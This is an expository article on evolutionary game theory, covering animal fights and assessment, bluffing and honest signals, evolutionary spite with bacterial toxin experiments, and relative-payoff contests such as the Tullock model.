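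Suppose a fight kills the loser, and an animal that walks away can expect F offspring over the rest of its life. Winning adds V offspring to that number. With even odds, fighting gives an average of (V + F)/2 and leaving gives F, so fighting is better whenever V is greater than F. If V is 4 and F is 10, an animal that fights can expect 7 offspring and one that walks away can expect 10. If V is still 4 but F is 1, fighting gives 2.5 and leaving gives 1, even though half of the animals that fight die.

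Grafen argued that when territories last a long time, breeding requires one, and vacancies are rare, an intruder that always yields to owners will almost never breed, so it has little to lose by attacking. He called this the desperado effect. It can undermine respect for ownership even when owners are stronger, because a small chance of winning a territory is better than almost no chance of breeding.

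The same problem affects any rule under which some animals always lose. Yielding to larger adults is unstable if only winners breed, since the smallest adult would never win. Yielding to older animals can be stable, because the young will eventually be old. Ownership can also settle minor contests. Male speckled wood butterflies compete for patches of sunlight on the forest floor. These patches soon disappear and others form, so a male that leaves one has a good chance of finding another.

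Grafen's argument weakens the case that conventions explain restraint in general, because conventions work best where little is at stake. It also suggests another reading of field observations. An animal may visit many territories to find one that is vacant or weakly defended, and leave whenever it meets a strong owner. An observer would record many peaceful victories for owners and might miss the one real fight at the end of the search.

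Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar argued in 1990 that selection favours fights to the death when the contested resource accounts for most of the breeding an animal can still expect. Maynard Smith and Price's species in which a male fights only once in his life is an extreme case. Moore and colleagues (2008) cite the 1990 work for the related prediction that animals may stop assessing their opponents when the stakes are this high. Learning that an opponent is stronger has little value to an animal that would have to fight anyway. But if the contestants are close relatives and a fight might kill both, an animal may pass on more copies of its genes by letting the other win, even if it dies as a result.

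### Finding out who is stronger

When animals do have a future to protect, the weaker one benefits from learning that it is weaker before it gets hurt. Maynard Smith and Parker modelled this as a butting match between two rams. Winning the match adds 10 to a ram's payoff, while losing rounds one to five subtracts 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 respectively. The stronger ram's chance of winning stays the same from round to round, but neither ram knows at the start which is stronger. After losing a round, a ram can retreat or continue.

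| Stronger ram's chance of winning a round | Stable strategy |
|---|---|
| 95–100% | Retreat after losing round 1 |
| 85–90% | Retreat after losing round 2 |
| 70–80% | Retreat after losing round 3 |
| 50% | 28% retreat after losing round 1, 72% after losing round 4 |

If the stronger ram always wins, a single round shows which one is stronger, and the loser should leave. When the outcome of each round is less certain, one loss is weaker evidence, so it is worth risking more to continue. When the rams are equally strong, the rounds give no information, and the stable strategy is to choose at random how long to continue, as in the war of attrition.

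Enquist and Leimar developed this idea in the 1980s into the sequential assessment model. Each exchange of displays or blows gives both animals a noisy measurement of their relative strength. An animal combines these measurements into an estimate, and gives up once it is sure enough that it is the weaker one. Early on, only a very unfavourable estimate justifies leaving, because a few measurements may mislead. As measurements accumulate, the estimate becomes more reliable and a smaller disadvantage is enough. Badly matched animals should therefore separate after a short display, and the longest and most dangerous fights should be between equals. *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* (Parker and Rubenstein, 1981) similarly found that selection favours short contests when the losses from fighting are large relative to the prize, each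 round is informative and the difference in strength is large.

Funnel-web spiders appear to assess each other in this way. According to Maynard Smith's 1989 article, they vibrate the web early in a contest, which reveals any difference in mass. The lighter spider then retreats. Gluing a small lead weight to a likely loser's back can turn it into a winner. The weight presumably doesn't make the spider a better fighter, so its opponent must be reacting to the apparent difference in mass.

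Long fights between equals are weaker evidence that animals assess their opponents, because animals that know only their own strength may also fight this way. If each persists until it is exhausted, two strong animals will fight for a long time. Male dung flies do seem to assess their opponents when they struggle over a female. In *Dung fly struggles*, Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker found that a male's behaviour depended on his size relative to his opponent, and that the attacker was almost always the larger male. This also fits Grafen's suggestion that attackers choose owners they can beat.

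### Threats and bluffs

A spider can't easily fake its weight, and only a large toad can produce a very deep croak, but a show of anger is easier to fake. In the 1973 simulation, the best response to a Hawk was to leave at once. Maynard Smith and Price pointed out that if animals could recognise Hawks in advance, looking recklessly angry would drive opponents away, so cautious fighters would evolve to look furious. Once most displays of fury were false, selection would favour animals that ignored them. Only a fury that is impossible to fake, as musth may be, would keep its advantage.

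Maynard Smith and Parker worked out the similar case of an animal that looks larger than it is, perhaps because of a mane. If C is greater than V and opponents can't detect the bluff, a bluffer that still behaves according to its true size can always invade. It attacks only when its opponent will retreat, so it never gets into a serious fight.

Selection may then favour animals that can see through the mane, but this ability also exposes some false differences that would have settled a contest peacefully, so the two animals may fight. If it exposes such differences as often as it reveals real ones that the manes had hidden, it spreads only when C is less than 2V. Bluffing can therefore persist where injuries are severe, even if animals could evolve to detect it.

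Under the handicap principle, which Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975, a signal is reliable if it burdens the animal more than conveying the message requires, and if it burdens a weak animal proportionally more than a strong one. Simulations let researchers test this with many animals signalling to each other at once.

### Do honest threats evolve in simulations?

de Bourcier and Wheeler (1995), in *Aggressive Signaling Meets Adaptive Receiving*, extended a simulation they had first described in 1994. They put 30 simulated animals on a flat square with 1,200 pieces of food. Each animal gained 45 units of energy from a piece of food, lost 100 for each time step spent fighting, died at zero and produced one offspring on reaching 1,000. There was no separate score for success. Each animal also had a level of aggression, which rose when it moved towards another animal and slowly fell otherwise. More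 aggressive animals were more likely to approach others, and animals tended to move away from those that signalled a threat. Driving others off left more food.

In the first experiment, each animal inherited a tendency to exaggerate its aggression by between 0 and 100%. When signalling used only 0.002 units of energy per unit of aggression signalled, animals that exaggerated by more than 75% dominated in every run. When signalling used a hundred times as much energy, the more honest animals did best, but those that exaggerated by 25–50% survived alongside those that exaggerated less. De Bourcier and Wheeler couldn't remove the remaining bluff by raising the energy required much further, because the whole population then died out.

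These animals had to treat every signal as true. In a second experiment, animals could also signal less aggression than they had, and they inherited how much weight they gave to incoming signals, from zero to double. When signaling carried little penalty, heavy exaggeration was again the most successful strategy most of the time. Even so, the animals that gave signals the most weight did best, because they had no other information about their opponents and ignoring threats led to damaging fights.

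When signalling carried a high penalty, animals mostly signalled less than half their real aggression, and receivers gave the signals up to double weight. If an animal signals half its aggression and the receiver doubles the signal, the receiver responds as it would to an accurate signal, but the signaller bears only half the penalty. De Bourcier and Wheeler interpreted this as something close to the handicap principle, with occasional cheating.

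Threats thus stayed roughly honest only when making them was a substantial handicap to the animal. They could be honest only about an animal's current aggression, because the simulated animals didn't differ in fighting ability. De Bourcier and Wheeler described the second experiment as an early stage of the work and based their account on two illustrative runs.

Noble (1998), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication Systems*, tested whether animals would evolve to reveal their strength. Biologists had suggested that many signals began as movements that must come before an action, such as a dog baring its teeth before biting. In Noble's simulation, each of two animals moved along a line with attack at one end and flight at the other. Reaching either end took at least four time steps, so an opponent could see an attack coming. The resource was worth 100, and an animal lost the contest after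 suffering 200 units of damage. Strength determined how much damage an animal inflicted, and varied randomly between contests. Small neural networks controlled the animals, and Noble evolved populations of 100 for 5,000 generations.

Noble did ten runs in each of three conditions, in which animals could see their opponent's movements, could not see them, or could see them and also knew the opponent's true strength. If movements had become honest signals of strength, animals that saw only movements should have done about as well as those that also knew strength, but they did much worse. With strength varying continuously, 28% of contests ended in all-out fights when animals saw only movements, compared with 43.5% when they could not see them. However, seeing movements did not make the fights more likely to be between well-matched animals, which would have happened if weaker animals had recognised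 stronger opponents and left. *Tough guys don't dance*, Noble's shorter account with slightly different figures, reports no significant difference even in the number of fights.

Strong animals tended to open more aggressively. In one typical run, the strongest made the most aggressive possible first move about 42% of the time, compared with about 25% for the weakest. Neither a separate signalling channel nor a memory of the opponent's first move led to honest signals.

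These results count against Enquist's 1985 model, in which free signals of strength could be honest. In that model, honesty is stable if a weak animal attacked by a strong one loses more than half the value of the resource plus what it would lose fighting an equal. Noble thought his simulation failed to meet this condition because a weak animal whose bluff failed could usually run away before it was badly hurt. The condition might hold where escape is difficult.

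The failure of honest signals to evolve in Noble's work doesn't prove that they would be unstable once established. The animals that saw only movements had a negative average payoff, while always fleeing would have earned them zero, so evolution hadn't reached an ESS. Repeated meetings, which Noble left out, may also matter. *Cheap talk when interests conflict* presents a model in which honest signals that take little effort to produce can evolve between opponents that meet repeatedly.

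Matthias Scheutz and Paul Schermerhorn studied how best to use an opponent's signals. In their simulations, when two agents wanted the same food, the agents played a game in which each could continue or give up. In *The Role of Social Control Systems in Conflict Resolution* (2003), Scheutz and Schermerhorn compared "asocial" agents, which followed only their own tendency to continue, with "social" agents, which also considered their opponent's. The social agents could do better. In *The Role of Signaling Action Tendencies in Conflict Resolution* (2004), they found that using displayed tendencies generally helped, but that agents that decided partly by chance sometimes did better than agents that relied entirely on the displays, especially against liars. A liar can easily manipulate an agent that always responds to a display in the same way, but can't be sure what a partly random one will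 do.

Agents that did well in these contests didn't always do well in the wider competition for food. Scheutz found in *Cross-level Interactions Between Conflict Resolution and Survival Games* that agents with an inferior conflict strategy could still survive better than their rivals if they searched for food in the right way.

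## Can selection favour harm that also costs the one who inflicts it?

Evolutionary spite lowers the lifetime fitness of both the actor and the victim, unlike fighting over food or territory. Because spite leaves the actor with fewer offspring, a gene for it can spread only if the harm benefits enough other carriers of the gene.

### Hamilton's rule and negative relatedness

Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, introduced the standard way to count such effects. His measure, inclusive fitness, includes an individual's effects on the fitness of others, weighted by how closely related they are. It leads to a condition that biologists call Hamilton's rule. A behaviour spreads if

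relatedness × effect on the recipient > cost to the actor

Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so helping a sibling spreads if the benefit is more than twice the cost. Harmful behaviour has a negative effect on the recipient, so relatedness multiplied by this effect can exceed a positive cost only if relatedness is also negative.

Negative relatedness sounds impossible, since no one can share less than none of their genes. But relatedness is a comparison. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, compare the victims of harm with the bystanders who gain when the victims compete less. Let Q₁ be the chance that the actor shares a gene with a victim, and Q₂ the chance that it shares the gene with a bystander. The actor's relatedness to the victim is then

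R = (Q₁ − Q₂) / (1 − Q₂)

Relatedness between actor and victim is negative whenever victims are less like the actor than bystanders are. The formula assumes a fixed number of places in the next generation, so whatever fitness the actor and victim lose goes to the bystanders.

For example, suppose an actor gives up 1 unit of fitness to take 5 from a victim, and the bystanders gain 6 between them. The actor shares the gene with 10% of potential victims and 40% of bystanders. On average, carriers lose 1 through the actor and 0.5 through the victim, but gain 2.4 through the bystanders, so the gene spreads. Hamilton's rule gives the same answer. The actor's relatedness to the victim is (0.1 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = −0.5, and −0.5 × −5 = 2.5, which is more than the 1 unit the actor loses. If victims were as likely as bystanders to carry the gene, relatedness would be zero and the gene would decline.

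### Harming a random rival

In a small population, harm can spread even if the actor chooses its victim at random. Suppose an actor pays c to take b from one of the other N − 1 members. The others lose b/(N − 1) each on average, so the actor does better than they do if

b/(N − 1) > c

With b = 5 and c = 1, this requires fewer than six individuals. The table shows what happens to the actor's offspring if each adult would otherwise produce 10 young, which then compete for N places.

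| Population size (N) | Average loss to each of the others | Actor's surviving offspring | A bystander's surviving offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.02 | 1.14 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 1.01 |

In a population of five, each individual would average one surviving offspring without the harm. An actor that inflicts it produces 9 young instead of 10, but the harm reduces competition so much that slightly more of them survive. Bystanders do even better because they face less competition without producing fewer young. The harmful behaviour still spreads because the victim's loss brings the others' average number of surviving offspring below the actor's.

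If b is a benefit that individuals normally get from each other's good behaviour, and spite consists of destroying it, a spiteful individual can take away more as good behaviour becomes more valuable. Under this condition, raising the benefits of prosocial behaviour can therefore lead selection to favour spite instead. Forber and Smead described this strange result in 2014, and Heydon (2023) examines it in *Exploring an Evolutionary Paradox*.

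The advantage shrinks quickly as the population grows. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) models the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. It also finds that spite became rarer in larger populations when selection was strong.

### Spite or selfishness?

Biologists disagree about whether harming a random rival is spite. In 1970 Hamilton suggested measuring relatedness against the whole population, including the actor. Since the actor is identical to itself, everyone else is less like it than average, and its relatedness to each of them is −1/(N − 1). Putting this into Hamilton's rule gives the threshold b/(N − 1) > c, so the harm looks like spite toward negatively related victims.

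In 1979, Knowlton and Parker applied similar reasoning to territories. They argued that an animal might hold more land than it could use in order to keep others from breeding, and called this indiscriminate spite.

Patel and colleagues reply that such harm is selfish. They define fitness as the number of offspring that survive to adulthood, and by that measure an actor in a population of five gains from the harm. The cost c in the threshold includes only the actor's initial loss, not what its offspring gain from weaker competition. Hamilton's 1970 method puts that gain on the other side of the rule, where it looks like a benefit to relatives. If we count the actor separately from the bystanders, randomly chosen victims are as related to it as the bystanders are, so its relatedness to the victims is zero.

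Patel and colleagues also reanalysed the territory model. Claiming more land reduces an animal's fecundity and takes resources from its neighbours, but it leaves fewer young to compete for space in the next generation. Both ways of counting give the same territory size, 1/(aN), where a is the fecundity lost per unit of land and N is the population size. Doubling the population therefore halves the territory. As territories evolve towards this size, a larger one always increases its owner's fitness, so Patel and colleagues classify claiming more land as selfish.

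Much of this dispute is about how to define spite. Both sides predict the same threshold and the same territories, so observing whether the behaviour spreads can't settle it. D. B. Krupp proposed in 2013 that biologists classify harm only by its immediate effects, which would make oversized territories spiteful again. Patel and colleagues are right, however, that the actor in a small population is not spiteful if spite is defined by lifetime fitness.

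Random harm benefits the actor only through its own share of the reduced competition, so it should be most intense where rivals are few. Male fig wasps, which fight over the females inside a single fig, fit this prediction. Their fighting increases sharply as the number of males in the fig falls. The species as a whole can be numerous, as long as competition takes place in small groups. If the harm depended on the whole population being very small, biologists would seldom see it, because such populations tend to die out, as Hamilton recognised.

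Harm that spares relatives can spread in much larger groups, because the actor doesn't need to benefit personally. The clearest cases involve actors that can't have offspring. Susan Milius, in Science News, describes parasitic wasp larvae that become sterile soldiers and kill unrelated larvae inside the same host. The killing reduces competition, which can help the soldiers' relatives even though the soldiers have no young of their own.

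### Bacterial toxins

The best-tested case is the production of bacteriocins, protein toxins that kill competing bacteria. Making them uses resources, and a cell may have to burst to release them. The gene for a toxin is linked to a gene for immunity to it, so the toxin kills cells that lack the genes but not those that carry them, even if the bacteria cannot recognise relatives.

In *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, Inglis, Roberts and colleagues (2011) tested when this behaviour spreads. They started with equal numbers of two strains of the bacterium, one that makes a toxin and one that is sensitive to it. Each experimental population consisted of six tubes. In some populations, each tube started with a single strain, and in others, each started with both.

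The researchers also varied the scale of competition. For local competition, they grew samples from each tube on separate plates and chose the next generation's founders from randomly selected plates, so a tube gained nothing by producing more bacteria. For global competition, they mixed the contents of all the tubes before choosing founders, so tubes that produced more bacteria contributed more founders. They repeated the transfer five times and ran six replicates of the experiment.

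| | Local competition | Global competition |
|---|---|---|
| One strain per tube | No significant change | Sensitive strain took over every population |
| Two strains per tube | Toxin producers increased | Toxin producers increased |

When each strain grew alone, the toxin had no victims and only slowed its producers' growth. The slower growth put them at a disadvantage under global competition but made no difference when every tube counted equally. When the strains shared a tube, the producers killed their competitors and spread. They did best under local competition, but whether they shared a tube with victims mattered more than the scale of competition.

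The two strains also differed in other genes, so Inglis and colleagues included a mutant of the producer strain that could not make this toxin. Grown separately, the sensitive strain outgrew the producer but not the mutant, which indicates that making the toxin slows growth. In a shared tube, the producer had a very large advantage over the sensitive strain, much greater than the mutant's. This is good evidence that the toxin caused the difference. The experiment didn't measure the lifetime fitness of individual cells, but each tube started with about a million of them, so one cell's share of any food freed by its toxin would have been tiny, and a cell that burst would have got none.

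The same researchers used a simple model to explain why local competition helps toxin producers. Suppose making the toxin reduces growth by 1% and exposure to it reduces a sensitive cell's growth by 10%. If tubes start with two randomly chosen cells and competition is entirely local, producers have an advantage however rare they are. If competition is entirely global, they have an advantage only when they make up more than 10% of the whole population. Below that, most of the benefit from killing competitors goes to bacteria elsewhere that don't carry the toxin gene.

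The producers' advantage also depends on how common they are within a tube. In short competitions, they could spread from 1% of the bacteria, but their advantage was greatest when they started at 50%. Rare producers kill few competitors and non-carriers get most of the freed food, while common producers have few competitors left to kill.

The frequency at which toxin producers do best changes if their victims also exploit them. *Spite versus cheats* (Inglis, Brown and Buckling, 2012) tested toxin producers against sensitive bacteria that made little of a shared iron-gathering molecule but used what others made. The producers did well at high frequencies as well as intermediate ones. In infected caterpillars, toxin producers competing with these cheats reached lower densities than otherwise identical bacteria without the toxin, and the infections were less virulent. Conflict among bacteria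 can therefore benefit their host. *Interference competition and parasite virulence* (2004) likewise reports that caterpillars infected with strains that could kill each other suffered less than those infected with a single strain.

Evidence from strains collected in nature is harder to interpret. *Antagonistic interactions peak at intermediate genetic distance in clinical and laboratory strains* found that *Pseudomonas* strains inhibited each other most when they were moderately different genetically. This resembles the peak at intermediate frequencies in the experiments, but the study did not vary how common the producers were. Close relatives share some immunity, and ecological differences may explain why more distant strains also inhibit each other less.

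### When agents choose whom to meet

Spite can also spread among agents that have no genes or relatives, if they choose their partners and copy successful behaviour. Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021), in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, simulated 50 agents that were either Social or Spiteful. Two Social agents each get 1 when they meet. A Spiteful agent pays c to take b from its partner, with b and c adding up to 1. These are the payoffs for b = 0.8 and c = 0.2:

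| Payoff to | against Social | against Spiteful |
|---|---|---|
| Social | 1 | 0.2 |
| Spiteful | 0.8 | 0 |

Social earns more than spite against either kind of partner, so spite disappears if agents meet at random. In each round of the simulation, every agent chose one other agent to visit. The more it earned from a visit, the more likely it became to visit the same agent again. Agents could not control who visited them. Occasionally an agent considered copying another, usually one it met often, and did so if that agent had averaged a higher payoff per meeting in the last round.

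Fulker and colleagues ran 200 simulations of a million rounds for each setting. When b was large enough relative to c, spite took over the population, even if only one agent was Spiteful at the start. The small-population effect doesn't explain this, because with 50 agents it would require b to be more than 49 times c, and the highest ratio tested was 10.

Spite spreads because all agents learn to visit Social ones. Spiteful agents therefore receive few visits and mostly meet Social agents they have chosen, while Social agents receive visits from both kinds. Fulker and colleagues show the effect in a simplified model with one Spiteful agent. With the payoffs in the example above, this agent earns 0.8 from its only meeting. Its Social victim has three meetings on average. The victim earns 1 from visiting a Social agent, 1 from hosting another, and 0.2 from the Spiteful visitor. Its average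 is 2.2/3, or about 0.73, which is less than 0.8, so it may copy the agent that harmed it. In general, spite spreads in this model if 3b − c > 2, which means that the victim must lose more than three times as much as the Spiteful agent.

The result depends on comparing average payoffs, which do not reflect the main disadvantage of being Spiteful, that others stay away. The victim has more meetings, so its total is 2.2, compared with 0.8 for the Spiteful agent. When Fulker and colleagues made agents imitate whoever had the highest total, spite quickly died out and every population became Social. Totals are probably the better measure when each meeting provides food or some other resource that accumulates. Averages may suit cases where people judge a behaviour by how well it usually turns out. Spite still emerged often, though less reliably, in a version closer to biological reproduction, where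 agents copied strategies in proportion to their success.

An older condition for the spread of spite uses a single number, r, which is the probability that an individual meets someone with the other strategy rather than someone chosen at random. Spite does better if r > c/b, so in the example r would have to exceed 0.25.

This condition fails in the network because one average can't describe both types. Spiteful agents meet their own kind less often than chance would predict, while Social agents meet theirs more often. These tendencies roughly cancel, so the population looks almost randomly mixed even as spite spreads. In the simplified model with 50 agents, agents meet their own kind slightly more often than chance would predict when the first Spiteful agent invades, but the older condition requires them to do so much less often than chance.

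For spite to take over, the agents also had to discount past payoffs quickly enough. Otherwise, they kept visiting former Social agents that had turned Spiteful. Where spite did take over, no Social agents were left to exploit, and apart from occasional copying errors, everyone earned 0 instead of 1.

Whether this is strictly spite depends on how fitness is defined. A Spiteful agent always earns less from a meeting than it would have by being Social. But if fitness means the number of agents that copy a strategy, harming a neighbour can increase it, because the neighbour compares itself with the agent that harmed it.

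### Harm that outlasts the actor

*The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* (Mullon, Peña and Lehmann, 2024) models harm that spreads through a damaged environment. Individuals live in patches and can give up some of their own fitness to make a lasting change, good or bad, to something such as a shared resource or the level of a toxin. The change moves between patches and gradually fades. In the main version of the model, each generation dies before its changes affect the next, so individuals lose fitness by making them and never benefit.

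Selection favours improving the environment if the effects tend to reach places where the actor's descendants live, and damaging it if they tend to reach places where other families live. Spite therefore evolves most easily when offspring settle nearby and pollution travels far. The researchers simulated a grid of 169 patches with 50 adults each. Offspring usually stayed in their home patch or moved only a short distance, while pollution travelled eight patches on average. The population evolved to pollute even though polluting harmed the polluter, at close to the mathematically predicted level. When offspring and environmental changes both moved little and the changes lasted a long time, selection favoured altruism instead.

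The model is a partial exception to the claim that true spite requires kin discrimination. Its individuals can't recognise relatives and don't choose their victims. Even so, the victims are less related to the polluter than the average member of their generation, as Hamilton's rule requires, because the pollution drifts away from the polluter's family. Mullon and colleagues also found that this kind of harm evolves less easily when adults survive for many generations and the effects fade slowly, since a polluter may then live long enough to harm itself.

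## What happens when selection compares rivals with one another?

The usual ESS test leaves out the advantage that a mutant in a small population can gain by making its competitors worse off. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, rewrote the definition to allow for this. A strategy is a finite-population ESS if a single mutant can't get a higher payoff than the others, who all use the strategy. A mutant that reduces its own payoff can therefore invade, as long as it reduces the others' payoffs by more.

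Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games*, give an extreme example:

| Payoff to | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0 |

A earns more than B against either opponent, and two As get the highest payoff, 4 each, so A is the ESS of a large population. In a population of only two, a mutant B that meets an A cuts its own payoff from 4 to 2 but leaves the A with 1. B takes over because it has twice its competitor's payoff. Both players then earn 0, and a lone A can't reinvade because it would earn 1 to B's 2.

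Schaffer showed that a finite-population ESS is an equilibrium among players who each try to maximise their relative payoff, which is their own payoff minus the average payoff of their competitors. In an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The proof is short for two players, whose relative payoffs are both zero when they use the same strategy. That strategy resists invasion if no mutant can get a positive relative payoff, and under the same condition, a player who cares only about relative payoff has no reason to switch.

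Relative payoffs always add up to zero, so one competitor can gain only if others lose. With two competitors, lowering the rival's payoff by 1 is worth as much as raising one's own by 1. With N competitors, lowering one rival's payoff by 1 is worth only 1/(N − 1) as much, so harming a random rival works only in small populations.

Schaffer found that smaller populations play Hawk more often in the Hawk-Dove game, as Neill (2004) reports in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*. If everyone meets everyone else, the stable frequency of Hawk is (V/C) × N/(N − 2), up to a maximum of 100%. With V = 40 and C = 100, that is 50% in a population of 10, 40.8% in a population of 100, and 40% in an infinite population.

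The effect of population size usually fades like this, but Neill found games in which it never disappears. Suppose users of the common strategy earn 2 from each other and 0 from a mutant, while the mutant earns 2 from them and −1 from its own kind. The common strategy is an ESS by the original definition. Yet a single mutant always earns 2, and the others average slightly less because they sometimes meet it. Mutants have the advantage until there are three of them, however large the population is. Three mutants hardly matter in a population of a million, unless a different mutant arrives that does very well against them, in which case the two kinds could take over together.

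### A contest of effort

Economists have studied relative payoffs most closely in a contest where each player's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. Players use up their effort whether they win or lose. Gordon Tullock introduced this model in 1980 to study lobbying.

Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100, and spend x and y. The first player's average payoff is

100x/(x + y) − x

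Someone who cares only about this payoff keeps adding effort until another unit brings in exactly what it costs. The gain from another unit is 100y/(x + y)², so the condition is

100y/(x + y)² = 1

The players are identical, so we can set y = x. The condition becomes 25/x = 1, so each player spends 25. Together they spend half the prize, and each earns 25 on average.

A relative-payoff maximiser subtracts the rival's payoff, which gives

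100(x − y)/(x + y) − x + y

The best effort now satisfies 200y/(x + y)² = 1. Setting y = x gives 50/x = 1, so each player spends 50. Their combined effort equals the value of the prize, and each gains nothing on average. Effort is worth twice as much to these players because every percentage point they add to their own chance of winning is also subtracted from their rival's.

These payoffs show why selection between two players leads to 50:

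| Efforts | Payoff to the mutant | Payoff to the other player |
|---|---|---|
| Both spend 25 | – | 25 |
| Mutant spends 50, other spends 25 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| Both spend 50 | – | 0 |
| Mutant spends 25, other spends 50 | 8.3 | 16.7 |

The mutant that raises its effort from 25 to 50 earns less than before, but more than its rival. Once both spend 50, a mutant that cuts back earns more than before, but its rival's earnings rise even more.

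Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov solved the contest for any number of players in 2004. Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, restates their result. With n players and a prize of V, own-payoff maximisers each spend (n − 1)V/n², and the finite-population ESS is to spend V/n. For a prize of 100:

| Players | Own-payoff maximisers: each (total) | Relative-payoff maximisers: each (total) |
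|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 (50) | 50 (100) |
| 3 | 22.2 (66.7) | 33.3 (100) |
| 5 | 16 (80) | 20 (100) |
| 10 | 9 (90) | 10 (100) |
| 100 | 0.99 (99) | 1 (100) |

The difference per player is V/n², so it shrinks quickly as the population grows. The total waste doesn't shrink, because relative-payoff maximisers always use up the whole prize, and players who maximise their own payoff use up nearly as much when there are many of them.

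Combined spending can exceed the value of the prize if extra effort is more effective. If the chance of winning depends on effort raised to the power 1.5, two relative-payoff maximisers competing for a prize of 100 each spend 75 and lose 25 on average. A mutant that refused to compete would lose nothing, but its rival would win the prize unopposed and earn 25, so selection would remove the mutant.

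Leininger doubts that this is overspending. He points out that players who maximise only their own payoffs would spend the same amounts if the losers had to supply the prize. With two players and a prize of 100, the winner would gain 100 and the other would lose 100, so the difference between winning and losing would be 200. Spending never exceeds this larger stake. He argues that contests in nature work this way, because whatever one animal takes is lost to the others. This explains why the players fight so hard, but they still spend as much. If the prize comes from outside the group, the players in the last example are still worse off than if none of them had competed.

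People in laboratory contests often spend more than they would if they were maximising only their own payoff. *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation* (Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger, 2018) cites evidence that spiteful preferences are partly responsible, and an experiment by Roman Sheremeta that compared several explanations and pointed to impulsiveness as the most important. Overspending is therefore weak evidence that people evolved to maximise relative payoff.

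The same reasoning casts doubt on an old argument in economics, associated with Milton Friedman, that firms behave as if they maximise profit because the others go out of business. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, argues that this fails when firms have market power. A firm can give up some profit in a way that reduces its profit-maximising competitors' profits by more, which makes it more likely to survive than they are, even if no one at the firm intends this. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2011), in *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, note that a finite-population ESS is often also where players end up if they imitate whoever did best.

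### When each meeting is a separate competition

Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, found that costly harm can spread even in an infinite population if selection acts on the result of each meeting. The replicator equation compares a strategy's payoff with the population average. In their model, two individuals instead compare their payoffs from the meeting they just had, and the one with less may switch to the other's strategy, with a probability proportional to the difference.

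A Dove always gets less than a Hawk it meets, so it may copy the Hawk's strategy. When two Hawks meet, one may be badly injured, but if it copies its opponent it is still a Hawk. Injuries therefore never reduce the number of Hawks, and Hawks replace all the Doves however large C is. A rare Hawk can spread even in a large population, where it can harm only a tiny fraction of the others, because it only has to do better than its opponent.

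Morgan and Steiglitz also considered mixtures of the two kinds of selection. Let α be the weight on the individual meeting, with the rest on average payoff. A strategy's success then depends on its own payoff minus α times its opponent's, and the stable share of Hawks is

(V/C) × (1 + α)/(1 − α)

until this reaches 100%. With V = 40 and C = 100, an α of 0.2 raises the share of Hawks from 40% to 60%. Hawks then average −2 and Doves 8, but the Hawks' victories over Doves make up for their lower average. Once α reaches about 0.43, only Hawks are left, and they average −30.

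In simulations with 1,000 individuals, V = 0.4 and C = 0.6, the number of Hawks settled at 667 when α was 0, 815 when it was 0.1, and 1,000 when it was 0.2 or 0.4. These results match the formula, which also agrees with Schaffer's Hawk-Dove result if α equals 1/(N − 1). A group of 11 animals that all meet each other is therefore as aggressive as an infinite population with an α of 0.1.

Morgan and Steiglitz thought α was probably small in nature, since most animals' reproduction depends on more than one encounter. They had no measurements of α in real animals, and offered the model as a guide to where biologists might look for spite. A large α seems most plausible where the loser of a single contest dies or copies the winner.

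Morgan and Steiglitz call the extra Hawks spiteful, and Schaffer says the same of his mutants. Both behaviours reduce the actor's payoff, but they leave more copies than the alternatives, so they are not evolutionary spite in the strict sense.

### Preferences that rivals can see

So far, selection has acted directly on behaviour. It can also act on the preferences that guide behaviour. Economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach. Players pursue their preferences, but their material payoffs determine how many copies of those preferences they leave. A player who enjoys a rival's loss can do better materially than one who cares only about their own payoff, because a rival who knows about the preference may back down.

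Suppose two people fish in the same lake. The more they fish in total, the less each catches per hour. Each person's payoff is their own hours × (12 − total hours). Here a selfish person cares only about their own payoff, while a spiteful person also values the other's loss as much as an equal gain of their own.

| Pair | Hours | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| One openly spiteful, one selfish | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
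| One secretly spiteful, one selfish | 6 and 4 | 12 and 8 |
| Both openly spiteful | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |

The openly spiteful person will fish for 6 hours whatever happens. The selfish one knows this and cuts back to 3, so the spiteful person earns 18 instead of 16. In a large population of selfish people, open spite would spread.

It wouldn't take over completely, because two such people earn nothing together. If people's preferences can differ only in how much weight they give to the other's loss, the stable weight in this example is one third of the weight they give to their own gain. Everyone then fishes for 4.5 hours and earns 13.5, less than the 16 they would earn if all were selfish. A lone selfish person would earn even less, about 13.0, because the others would fish more against someone they expected to give way. *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest* (Milchtaich and Zahojay, 2023)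 reports that in the effort contest too, mutual spite can only hurt the contestants and mutual altruism can only help them.

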